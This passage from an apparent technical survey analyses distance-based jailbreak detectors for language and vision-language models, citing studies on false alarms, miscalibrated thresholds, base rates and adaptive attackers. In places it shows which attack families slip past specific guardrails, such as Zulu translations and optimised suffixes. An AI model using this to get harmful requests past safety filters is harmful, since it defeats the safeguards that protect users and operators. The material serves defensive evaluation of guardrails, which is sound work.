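An operator can still use distance without treating it as a test for harm. When a prompt is far from everything in a guardrail's training data, the guardrail's verdict has little evidence behind it, whether or not the prompt is harmful. The operator therefore has reason to send the prompt to a slower, more careful check. If the check works, the user with the chest scan gets an answer after a short delay. But the check can't catch an attack whose features overlap with those of familiar prompts, because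 the detector never sends it to be checked. How useful this approach is also depends on how many harmless prompts the detector flags.

### A near-perfect score and one new dataset

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, studied models that accept images as well as text. They began with an existing test designed for JailDAM, a detector that learns to compress and rebuild harmless inputs and flags those it rebuilds badly. The fitting data were 414 harmless examples from the MM-Vet v2 collection, and the test data were the remaining fifth of that collection and three collections of attacks.

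Two simple detectors did very well on it, though neither was fitted on any attacks. One used Mahalanobis distance from the harmless examples, and the other used distance to the third-nearest harmless example.

| Detector | Source of the embeddings | AUROC, all attacks | Lowest AUROC on one collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | LLaVA, the protected model | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Nearest-neighbour | LLaVA | 0.964 | 0.952 |
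| Mahalanobis | FLAVA, a general image-and-text encoder | 0.977 | 0.970 |
| Nearest-neighbour | FLAVA | 0.887 | 0.855 |
| JailDAM | CLIP, another general encoder | 0.955 | 0.913 |

However, every harmless test input came from MM-Vet, the collection used to fit the detector, so it could score almost perfectly by recognising MM-Vet and flagging everything else.

Hua and colleagues tested this possibility on JailDAM. They kept the trained detector and one of the attack collections, but added harmless inputs from two new sources, VQA-RAD (questions about medical images) and text-only instructions from Alpaca.

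| JailDAM's result | Harmless inputs from MM-Vet only | With new harmless sources |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Precision | 94.9% | 56.9% |
| Recall | 97.6% | 94.5% |

Some of the fall in precision occurs simply because the test includes more harmless inputs, which lowers precision even if the detector flags the same share of them as before. AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of harmless inputs to attacks, so its fall shows that the new inputs were harder to separate from attacks.

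The medical questions were the hardest harmless inputs to tell apart from attacks. Hua and colleagues report an average reconstruction error of 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions. On average, JailDAM therefore rated the medical questions as slightly more suspicious than attacks, so no threshold could have accepted most of the medical questions and caught most of the attacks. The text-only instructions had lower errors.

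This is direct evidence against premise 3 for JailDAM. The paper doesn't report how the two simple detectors performed on the same medical questions. They might have done better, but their near-perfect scores on the original test are no reason to expect that.

### Comparing inputs with known attacks

The proposed remedy is a contrastive score, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), which treats an unfamiliar input as suspicious only if it is closer to the known attacks. RCS works in four steps:

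1. Choose a layer of the protected model where harmless and malicious inputs are well separated. Hua and colleagues did this with pairs of similar sentences, such as a question about sniping "the best deals" on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there.
2. Read the embedding at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to answer.
3. Train a small network to reduce the embedding from 4,096 numbers to 256, grouping inputs from the same dataset and pushing harmless and malicious inputs apart.
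4. Subtract the distance to malicious examples from the distance to harmless ones, and flag the input if the result exceeds a threshold.

The detector has two versions. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) fits a separate Gaussian to each dataset and uses the nearest harmless one and the nearest malicious one. K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) uses the distances to the 50th-nearest harmless example and the 50th-nearest malicious example.

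A harder test used detectors fitted on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious inputs. The test data included harmless inputs from new sources and a type of attack excluded from the fitting data. For KCD and MCD, the table shows averages over 20 runs at the layer with the highest AUROC.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, fitted to harmless inputs | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
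| JailDAM with a contrastive score | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| KCD on LLaVA | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD on LLaVA | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| KCD on Qwen2.5-VL | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| MCD on Qwen2.5-VL | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

The two JailDAM versions provide the cleanest test of the remedy because they use the same embeddings. The contrastive score greatly increased the share of attacks caught, but the false alarm rate fell by less than three percentage points. A higher threshold could have reduced false alarms further while missing some of the additional attacks, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

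KCD and MCD have much better AUROCs, but they still flagged between a tenth and a quarter of harmless inputs. A quarter of the harmless inputs came from XSTest, which contains safe questions deliberately written to sound dangerous, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower. The rate could also vary when engineers retrain the detector. On LLaVA, KCD's false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across the 20 runs, and the lowest rate in any run was 1.7%.

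The contrastive score only partly explains the good AUROCs. Hua and colleagues found that averaging the embedding over all tokens, instead of using the last token's, cut MCD's AUROC on LLaVA from 0.986 to 0.738. Skipping the step that reduces the embedding to 256 numbers cut it only to 0.950. They didn't test a one-class detector with the same embeddings on the harder data, so it is unknown how much the malicious examples themselves help KCD and MCD.

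### What the comparison costs

A contrastive detector can accept an attack that is unlike anything in its data. The invented distances below show why. The one-class detector flags any input more than 5 units from the harmless examples, and the contrastive detector flags any input with a positive score.

| Input | Distance to harmless examples | Distance to known attacks | One-class result | Contrastive result |
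|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless medical question | 9 | 12 | Flagged | Accepted (−3) |
| Attack similar to known ones | 8 | 3 | Flagged | Flagged (+5) |
| Attack unlike known ones | 12 | 14 | Flagged | Accepted (−2) |

The subtraction that removes the false alarm in the first row also makes the detector miss the attack in the last row. Under Premise 1, distance from known inputs should help detect new families of attack, but here the subtraction stops a new family's distance from counting as evidence of an attack.

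Hua and colleagues tested their detectors on conversations in which each request seems harmless but the malicious purpose gradually emerges. When the fitting data contained no attacks of this kind, accuracy on them was 11.2%, meaning the detectors missed nearly nine in ten. Adding five to ten examples improved accuracy sharply, and the detectors remained reliable on the original data. This helps a security team only after it has found examples of the new attack. These conversations are also hard for a one-class detector to catch, because they were written to resemble harmless ones.

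Hua and colleagues justify the contrastive score with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics. Suppose p(x | malicious) is the probability of an input x among malicious inputs, and p(x | harmless) is its probability among harmless ones. The lemma states that, for any fixed false-positive rate, the test that catches the most malicious inputs is to flag x when

p(x | malicious) / p(x | harmless)

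exceeds a threshold. This answers the objection that a model of familiar inputs lacks information about unfamiliar ones, but only if the malicious examples represent the attacks that the detector will face. A new family doesn't come from the distribution that those examples describe, so the lemma gives no guarantee for it.

MCD is also only a rough approximation to this ratio. For Gaussians, the logarithm of the ratio depends on the difference between *squared* distances, whereas MCD subtracts the distances themselves. This can change which unfamiliar inputs look most suspicious. An input at distance 1 from harmless examples and 3 from malicious ones gets an MCD score of −2, and an input at distances 10 and 11 gets −1, so the second ranks as more suspicious. With squared distances the scores are −8 and −21, and the first ranks as more suspicious.

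An operator could use both kinds of score, blocking inputs that are close to known attacks and sending those far from all known inputs for review. The medical question would then go to review with the new attack instead of being blocked outright, but a person or another system would still have to tell the two apart. None of these experiments included an attacker who adapted to the detector.

### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

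Premise 3 can fail even for inputs less unusual than medical scans, because ordinary users may write differently from the people whose prompts engineers used to set the threshold.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect on four detectors that use a language model's internal values:

- **MTK** compares a prompt's embeddings with stored harmless and malicious examples.
- **GradSafe** compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
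- **HiddenDetect** looks for signals related to refusal.
- **A linear probe** is a linear classifier trained on the internal values.

They also included a simpler detector based on *perplexity*, a measure of how low a probability a language model assigns to a piece of text. They tested all five detectors with Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna on twelve jailbreak families.

They set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real users.

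| Detector | Lowest FPR on ToxicChat | Highest FPR on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% | 19.8% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.2% | 17.4% |

The ranges cover the four language models. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance could raise a true 5% false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. The thresholds also produced false-alarm rates above 5% in 19 of 20 cases on WildChat, the collection of chatbot logs. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. The small sample wasn't the main cause either, because MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat produced fewer false alarms.

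Dolly also supplied some of the harmless reference examples for MTK and the linear probe, which partly explains their results. New Dolly prompts closely resembled those examples and got low scores, which led to a low threshold. Setting a Mahalanobis threshold on the same prompts used for fitting causes a similar error, but here the prompts were new and only their source was the same.

To reduce false alarms, Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds using about 1,000 real user prompts from ToxicChat. This brought the false-positive rates close to 5%, but the higher thresholds missed many more attacks. The figures for the linear probe, averaged over the twelve families, show how much detection fell.

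| Language model | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A paper could report the middle column as detection at a 5% false-positive rate, even though the detector flags between 12% and 20% of real users' harmless prompts.

Hua and colleagues' results include an extreme case of a misplaced threshold. Without the reduction to 256 numbers, MCD on a third model, InternVL3, had an AUROC of 0.810 but an accuracy of only 50.6%, about what a detector would get by flagging every input in an evenly divided test. The scores helped distinguish malicious inputs from harmless ones, but the threshold chosen on the training data was in the wrong place for the new data.

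### High AUROC and few attacks caught

A 5% false-positive rate may still be too high for a busy service. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give a 1% false-positive rate on real user prompts, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although mean AUROC was as high as 0.962. In the next table, SAA is the family of attacks that attach an optimised string of characters to a request.

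| Detector and model | Attacks | AUROC | Caught at 5% | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Mistral | SAA | 0.981 | 100% | 0.2% |
| GradSafe, Llama-2 | SAA | 0.957 | 81.2% | 0% |
| Linear probe, Mistral | SAA | 0.968 | 46.6% | 0% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | Mean of twelve families | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| MTK, Llama-2 | Mean of twelve families | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | Mean of twelve families | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

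A threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate depends on roughly the ten highest scores among 1,000 harmless prompts, so these figures are less certain than those at 5%. Even so, a fall from 100% to 0.2% shows how tightly one family's scores can cluster. Prompts made with one technique often get nearly the same score, so a small change in the threshold can determine whether all of them are caught or missed.

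At the 5% setting, 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model caught fewer than 20% of the prompts in at least one family despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 on that family. Nine still did so when SAA was excluded, eight of them on Zulu translations. On Llama-2, for example, MTK had an AUROC of 0.902 on Zulu prompts but caught only 3.4% of them.

These results cast doubt on Hua and colleagues' suggestion in the RCS paper that MCD's AUROC of nearly 0.99 would let an operator set the false-positive rate below 1% and still catch most attacks. If harmless and malicious scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.986 would correspond to catching about 78% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. But Tehabsim and colleagues found that detection rates for several families fell far below what this assumption predicts, so MCD's detection rate at 1% false positives has to be measured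 for each family.

The results on SAA also show that detectors can measure strangeness in very different ways. On Llama-3, MTK caught 96.9% of a set of 850 harmful requests without the optimised string, but only 0.7% with it attached. The string made the requests look more ordinary by MTK's measure. It looks like gibberish to a reader, and the perplexity detector caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1% setting. However, perplexity did poorly on fluent attacks, and its average detection rate across all twelve families at the 1% setting was at most 17.1%.

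All these percentages count attack prompts, many of which may not have worked. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained help someone could act on.

### Covering one family at the expense of others

A security team that finds its detector missing a family of attacks might add examples of that family to the detector's reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK, which uses 800 malicious reference prompts. They replaced 200 of them with prompts resembling SAA, refitted the detector and reset the threshold for 5% false alarms. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each figure is an average over three reference sets.

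| Language model | SAA caught, control | SAA caught, SAA-like references | Other families caught, control | Other families caught, SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama-2 the change closed most of the gap with no apparent loss elsewhere. On Llama-3 and Vicuna it closed the gap completely, but detection of the other eleven families fell by six or seven points. On Mistral it didn't help with SAA and removed most of the detector's ability to catch anything else. A team that tested only the newly added family would have missed these losses.

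A few errors in the reference data can also affect the results. On Llama-2, three prompts with formatting errors happened to fall near SAA prompts, and reference sets with more such errors tended to have a higher AUROC on SAA. Replacing the faulty prompts with normal ones lowered the AUROC, so part of MTK's apparent ability to recognise SAA came from these errors.

Because so much depends on the reference data, a result from one random draw can mislead. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the MTK evaluation with about 50 random seeds, which determine the reference examples and some other choices. The seed in the published settings gave the highest mean AUROC for three of the four language models and the second highest for the other. They draw no conclusion about why the developers chose those seeds, but a new installation with another seed should score somewhat lower.

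### How many flagged prompts are attacks

How much a false-positive rate affects an operator depends on how common attacks are. In AdaptiveGuard's test, slightly more than half of the prompts were attacks, and 96.8% of flagged prompts were attacks. With the same detection and false-positive rates, that percentage would be much lower in traffic where only 1% of prompts were attacks.

If 1,000 of 100,000 prompts were attacks, a detector with AdaptiveGuard's recall of 95.5% and realised false-positive rate of 3.5% (33 in 954) would flag 955 of the attacks and about 3,425 of the other 99,000 prompts. Attacks would make up about 22% of the 4,380 flagged prompts.

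The next table repeats the calculation for other conditions, with recall fixed at 95.5%. The lowest and highest rates that MTK produced on ToxicChat serve as examples of a threshold that transfers badly.

| False-positive rate | 10% of traffic is attacks | 1% is attacks | 0.1% is attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (AdaptiveGuard's nominal rate) | 91% | 49% | 9% |
| 3.5% (AdaptiveGuard's realised rate) | 75% | 22% | 3% |
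| 11.6% (MTK, lowest) | 48% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 27.2% (MTK, highest) | 28% | 3% | 0.4% |

The 22% could be too high or too low, because the 3.5% is the rate at which AdaptiveGuard wrongly treated familiar prompts as unfamiliar, and about two thirds of the familiar prompts in its test were plainly unsafe. If all the false alarms were on safe prompts, the rate for those would be 10.5%, and only about 8% of flagged prompts would be attacks. If all were on unsafe prompts, the detector made no false alarms on safe prompts in this test.

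The test also left out harmless prompts in unfamiliar formats. Suppose these make up 5% of harmless traffic, and the detector flags half of them and 3.5% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate then rises from 3.5% to 5.8%, and the share of flagged prompts that are attacks falls from 22% to 14%.

At the original 3.5% rate, a service that receives a million prompts a day and reviews those flagged as novel would have to review about 43,800 of them. At 30 seconds each, human review would take 365 hours of work a day, so most services would need an automated second check.

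Suppose this second check blocks 90% of the attacks sent to it and 5% of the harmless prompts. Of the original 100,000 prompts, the two stages together would block about 860 attacks and 171 harmless prompts. Attacks would make up 83% of blocked prompts, and the system would still stop 86% of all attacks. But these figures assume that the second check is as accurate on flagged prompts as on others. The distance detector flags prompts unlike its training data, so if the second check was trained on similar data, it is most likely to be wrong on those prompts.

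## What an adaptive adversary changes in principle

The detection rates reported so far come from fixed collections of attacks, not from an *adaptive adversary* who shapes inputs to avoid the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, strictly defines an adaptive attack. The attacker constructs it after the defence has been completely specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the *threat model*, which states the attacker's knowledge, resources and goals.

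### Knowledge, budget and aim

An attacker's knowledge of a distance detector can be divided into four levels.

| What the attacker knows | Example | What they can tell about a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | They reuse a published jailbreak, unaware that there is a filter | Nothing |
| The type of detector | They know that the filter flags prompts unlike ordinary customer questions | Roughly whether it looks unusual |
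| Its verdicts | They can see whether the filter blocked each prompt | The exact decision, after sending the prompt |
| Its parameters | They have the embedding network, class means, covariance matrix and threshold | The exact distance, without sending anything |

An attacker at the first level isn't adaptive. The other levels can overlap, since an attacker may see a filter's verdicts without knowing its type. An attacker who knows the type can also learn many of the parameters. Ganguly and colleagues' T3, for example, uses three published text encoders, so only the fitted model of safe text and the threshold could stay secret.

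The attacker's budget covers attempts, time and computing power. The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. If a detector flags 99% of working jailbreaks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 working jailbreaks has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, because prompts made with one technique tend to get similar scores. An operator can also suspend an account after a few flagged prompts, so the attacker needs new accounts to keep trying.

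The attacker aims to meet both of Wang and colleagues' conditions by passing the filter and getting the harmful answer. A test that measures only whether prompts pass the filter will overstate the attacker's success, because a prompt that asks for something harmless can easily pass.

An attacker can adapt by choosing among known techniques, without inventing a new attack family. On Llama-2, MTK caught only 3.4% of Zulu prompts at one setting, so an attacker who learned this would have little reason to try anything else.

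Average detection rates can hide how much an attacker gains by choosing a technique for each request. Suppose one technique gets five of ten harmful requests past a filter, and a second gets the other five past. Each technique succeeds half the time, but an attacker who picks the right one for each request succeeds every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore suggests running many attacks and scoring the defence on the best attack for each input.

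### The exact form of premise 4

Let W be the set of inputs that achieve the attacker's aim apart from passing the distance test. Each input in W gets past any ordinary classifier and makes the model give the harmful answer. Let A be the set of inputs inside the distance threshold τ:

A = {x : D(x) ≤ τ}

Here D(x) is the distance from x to the nearest known class. Premise 4 says that the two sets have no input in common:

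W ∩ A = ∅

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so W also needs a cut-off, such as including only prompts that work at least one time in ten. The operator can make premise 4 true by lowering τ until A is empty, but then the filter blocks every prompt. The filter is useful only if τ is high enough to let ordinary traffic through, as premise 3 requires.

In this strict form, the premise is probably false for most detectors tested so far. AdaptiveGuard missed between 47 and 58 of its 1,050 test jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether those prompts worked against a language model, but if even one did, W and A overlap. A more realistic premise is that finding an input in the overlap takes more resources than the attacker has. This depends on the attacker's knowledge and resources, so it can hold for a detector against one attacker but not another.

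Fitting the detector well doesn't establish either version. Known prompts determine the means, the covariance and the threshold, and therefore A, but they contain no information about where W lies. More data lets engineers estimate the boundary of A more accurately, but most of the region inside it will still contain no prompt that anybody has checked. Held-out attacks sample only the part of W that earlier attackers happened to use.

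What would support premise 4 is a reason why the property that makes an attack work is the property that the detector measures. A metal detector finds steel knives, but a ceramic knife also cuts, because a blade needs hardness and not metal. For a Base64 jailbreak, the reason would have two steps:

1. The attack works only because the text is unlike the data used in the model's safety training.
2. Any text unlike those data is also far from the detector's data in the detector's embedding.

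The first step is plausible for Base64 but fails for prompts that work by setting helpfulness against safety. The second can fail because the detector uses different data, and often a different network, from the protected model. The argument is stronger for detectors that read a refusal-related signal from the protected model, since a jailbreak has to stop that model from refusing. Someone would still have to show that a jailbreak can't prevent refusal while leaving the signal within its ordinary range.

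### No detector works against every kind of outlier

A defender might hope to avoid the problem by modelling ordinary text so well that anything else stands out. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that this can't work against every possible source of unfamiliar inputs. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

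1. The detector judges one input at a time.
2. It reduces the input to a single score, which may use perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution P.
3. Some different inputs get the same score, and P produces a variety of them.

If a detector gives different inputs the same score, there is another distribution, Q, that it can distinguish from P no better than by guessing. Q produces each score as often as P does, but changes which of the equally scored inputs appear. Any threshold therefore flags the same share of both distributions, and the AUROC is 0.5.

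The safe class in the earlier two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Its mean is (0, 0), and its variance is 1 horizontally and 4 vertically, so the points (2, 0) and (0, 4) both have a Mahalanobis distance of 2. Suppose a new kind of input has the same distribution of distances as the safe prompts, but every point lies on the vertical axis. On a plot, the safe prompts form a cloud and the new inputs form a line, but the distances alone can't separate them.

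Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify which outliers they want to detect. Researchers can choose a plausible set for photographs, such as house numbers, but the attacker chooses the jailbreaks, and an adaptive attacker has a reason to look for inputs with ordinary scores. The theorem refutes the claim that a good model of ordinary text is sufficient. It doesn't show that any input in Q is a working jailbreak, and it doesn't settle premise 4.

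Zhang and colleagues also show that no detector can perfectly separate a familiar source from an unfamiliar one if some inputs can come from both. For example, a nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about a fatal dose. A filter that reads only the question cannot block the poisoner without also blocking the nurse.

Generative models trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the training images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples. Better models could therefore fix some failures on natural outliers, but an adaptive attacker can look for whatever errors remain.

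Fang, Li and colleagues asked a related question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection *learnable* if one training method, given enough familiar data and no unfamiliar data, gets as close as desired to the best detector of the type it trains. The same method must do this for every allowed pairing of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

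If every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, detection isn't learnable for any non-trivial type of detector. Even if the two can't overlap, detection still isn't learnable when the type of detector has limited complexity (a finite *VC dimension*), can accept infinitely many inputs, and could in principle flag any given input. A Mahalanobis threshold on a fixed embedding meets all these conditions. This is because the training data are the same whichever outliers come later, so engineers can't use them to choose between two detectors that differ only on outliers.

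Fang and colleagues also found cases where detection is learnable. For standard neural networks, when no overlap is allowed, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length meet this condition, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, so no collection could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

A more useful case has a finite number of familiar distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single detector is nearly optimal on the familiar data and on every outlier distribution allowed with it. Fang and colleagues say that this theory supports detecting images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both meaning and style. A Base64 prompt among customer questions is a similar case. This support depends heavily on the inputs being clearly different, however, and an attacker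 need not send such inputs.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reports that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform definition of learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. That standard is reasonable for outliers that arise by accident, but it offers less protection against an attacker who chooses the case after the engineers have collected their data.

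### How image detectors fared

Researchers first met this problem with *adversarial examples*, images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Many assumed that the changes left a recognisable trace and proposed detectors to find it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten of these detectors and concluded that the properties people had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them. In effect, premise 4 had failed for images. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know which one was in use.

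Mahalanobis distance seemed to detect both unfamiliar and adversarial images well when Lee and colleagues proposed it in 2018. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2025) measured how it performs when an attack targets the distance score itself. The test used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, and the attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.043, so the altered unfamiliar images nearly always scored as more familiar than the altered familiar ones.

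This test is harsher than the conditions a guardrail operates under, because the attack altered both sets of images. Someone sending jailbreaks controls only their own prompts and can't make other users' prompts look strange. AUROC would probably have fallen less if the attack had altered only the unfamiliar images.

Developers who test their defences against adaptive attacks can still get misleading results. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences published at leading conferences, although the developers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated and that testers must design each test for the particular defence. Surviving a standard set of attacks is therefore only weak evidence that a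 detector will withstand an adaptive attacker.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proved, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, that detecting an adversarial input is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than one might expect.

The proof concerns a classifier that can either label an input or reject it. It is robust at distance ε around an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn it into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose ε is 8, and an attacker has moved x by up to 4 to produce x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

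1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search everything within 4 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

The search must succeed, because the detector accepts x and x is within 4 of x̂. Any other accepted input the search finds is also within 4 of x̂, so it is within 4 + 4 = 8 of x. The detector is robust at distance 8, so the label is correct.

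AdaptiveGuard has the same structure, since it labels familiar prompts and flags the rest. If it handled every rewording within some distance ε, the construction would give a classifier that correctly labelled every rewording within ε/2. So even with the option to flag a prompt as unfamiliar, the builders still have to solve the problem of recognising a disguised request.

For a neural network, the search in step 2 of the proof is generally intractable, so nobody can use the construction as a practical classifier. A robust detector could therefore exist even if no *efficient* robust classifier did. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, robust training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images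 but does much worse on new ones.

Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, though the detector is inefficient and its accuracy on unaltered images may fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack. Results from defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 in each colour value, and one detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8.

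Tramèr used the theorem to check claims for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. From the reported error rates of one of these, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, Tramèr calculated a robust accuracy of at least 81% for changes of up to 20 in each colour value. This implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy for changes of up to 10, but the best classifier then known had a robust accuracy of 59% for changes of that size.

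The gap doesn't prove that the detector's results were wrong, but a simple statistical test on a network's features is unlikely to produce such a breakthrough. Tramèr's more ordinary explanation is that most of the 14 papers tested their detectors on fixed attacks and treated the results as evidence about all attacks.

### Training a detector to resist attack

The main response has been *adversarial training*, which means training a network on inputs altered to fool it. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) found that detectors trained this way resisted small changes to images better than others did, and that a detector trained without it is highly unlikely to resist them.

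A detector's measured resistance to attack depends on how it is tested. ATOM was among the better detectors in one comparison, but Mirzaei and Mathis point out that its developers had attacked only the unfamiliar images. When Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, ATOM's AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.016, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data.

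Their own detector, AROS, tries to make the embedding itself resist small changes. Engineers build it in four steps:

1. Adversarially train an image classifier on the familiar classes, and use it to produce embeddings.
2. Fit a Gaussian to each class, as in a Mahalanobis detector, and draw artificial outliers from the regions where its density is low.
3. Add a *neural ordinary differential equation*, a layer that treats the embedding as the starting state of a system and lets it evolve. Training rewards stability, so that a slightly disturbed embedding drifts back towards the same resting point.
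4. Train a final layer to place familiar and artificial outlier embeddings far apart. Its estimated probability that an input is an outlier is the score.

The next table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. RODEO is an earlier detector built to resist attacks.

| Detector | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, ordinary network | 0.885 | 0.043 |
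| Mahalanobis, adversarially trained network | 0.814 | 0.256 |
| RODEO | 0.756 | 0.378 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 |

Two other attacks, one of which adapts to the defence, lowered AROS's AUROC a little further, to 0.789 and 0.764. Across 15 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images, AROS's mean AUROC under attack was 0.740, compared with about 0.44 for RODEO, though RODEO did slightly better on one pairing. Most of the gain came from the stability training. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced it with an ordinary training objective, AUROC under attack fell from 0.801 to 0.176.

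These results are strong evidence that a detector's weakness under attack can be reduced. But AROS was less accurate without an attack, with a mean AUROC of 0.820 compared with 0.934 for the best detector in the comparison. That detector fell to 0.016 under attack. AROS's error rates at a usable threshold are less encouraging. In the CIFAR-10 test, its FPR@95 was 39.3% without an attack and 45.2% with one. An operator couldn't run a filter that made errors on close to half of one kind of input.

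A stable resting point also guarantees only that *sufficiently small* disturbances die away, without specifying how small they must be. AROS encourages stability through penalties during training, so its resistance to changes of up to 8 in each colour value has been measured but not proved. Mirzaei and Mathis ran the attacks themselves, as the developers of many of the thirteen broken defences had done. A stronger attack designed by somebody else could lower the figures.

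### From images to text

The results of Zhang's and Fang's groups don't assume that the attacker makes only small changes to an input, so they apply to text as much as to images. Tramèr's theorem requires a distance between inputs that obeys the *triangle inequality*, meaning that going directly from x to z is never longer than going through y. Image researchers also use that distance to limit how much the attacker can change a picture. If no colour value changes by more than 8, the picture still shows the same thing, so the correct label is clear.

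Text has no agreed measure of distance. Counting changed characters gives a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but it doesn't track meaning. Adding "not" changes only a few characters and can reverse an instruction, while encoding a request in Base64 changes nearly every character and leaves the request the same. Judging whether two prompts mean the same thing fits an attacker's aim better, but it doesn't give a suitable distance, because in a chain of a hundred small paraphrases each can keep the meaning of the one before while the last asks for something different from the first. Tramèr notes a similar obstacle with stickers that fool image classifiers, where the usual measure of sticker size breaks the triangle inequality.

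Because the distance between embeddings obeys the triangle inequality, a small change in an embedding can change its distance from a known input only slightly. A method like AROS could in principle make a detector stable against such changes. But that stability would be guaranteed only for nearby vectors, and a reworded request can have an embedding far from that of the original. Engineers would also have to choose which rewordings to use in adversarial training, and attackers could use others.

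The lack of a limit favours the attacker, who may rewrite the whole prompt as long as the model still gives the harmful answer. Other differences favour the defender. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes to a prompt, whereas they nearly can to a colour value. A jailbreak must also draw out a specific and useful answer, while an attack on an image classifier may need only a wrong label. AROS's figures therefore can't be used to predict whether detection would work better or worse on prompts. Models that accept images are a partial exception, because an attacker can make the same small changes to those images.

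Without an agreed distance, a tester can still define the attacker by what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets. The tester should then report the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt both passed the filter and obtained the harmful answer.

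## What tests with adaptive attackers have found

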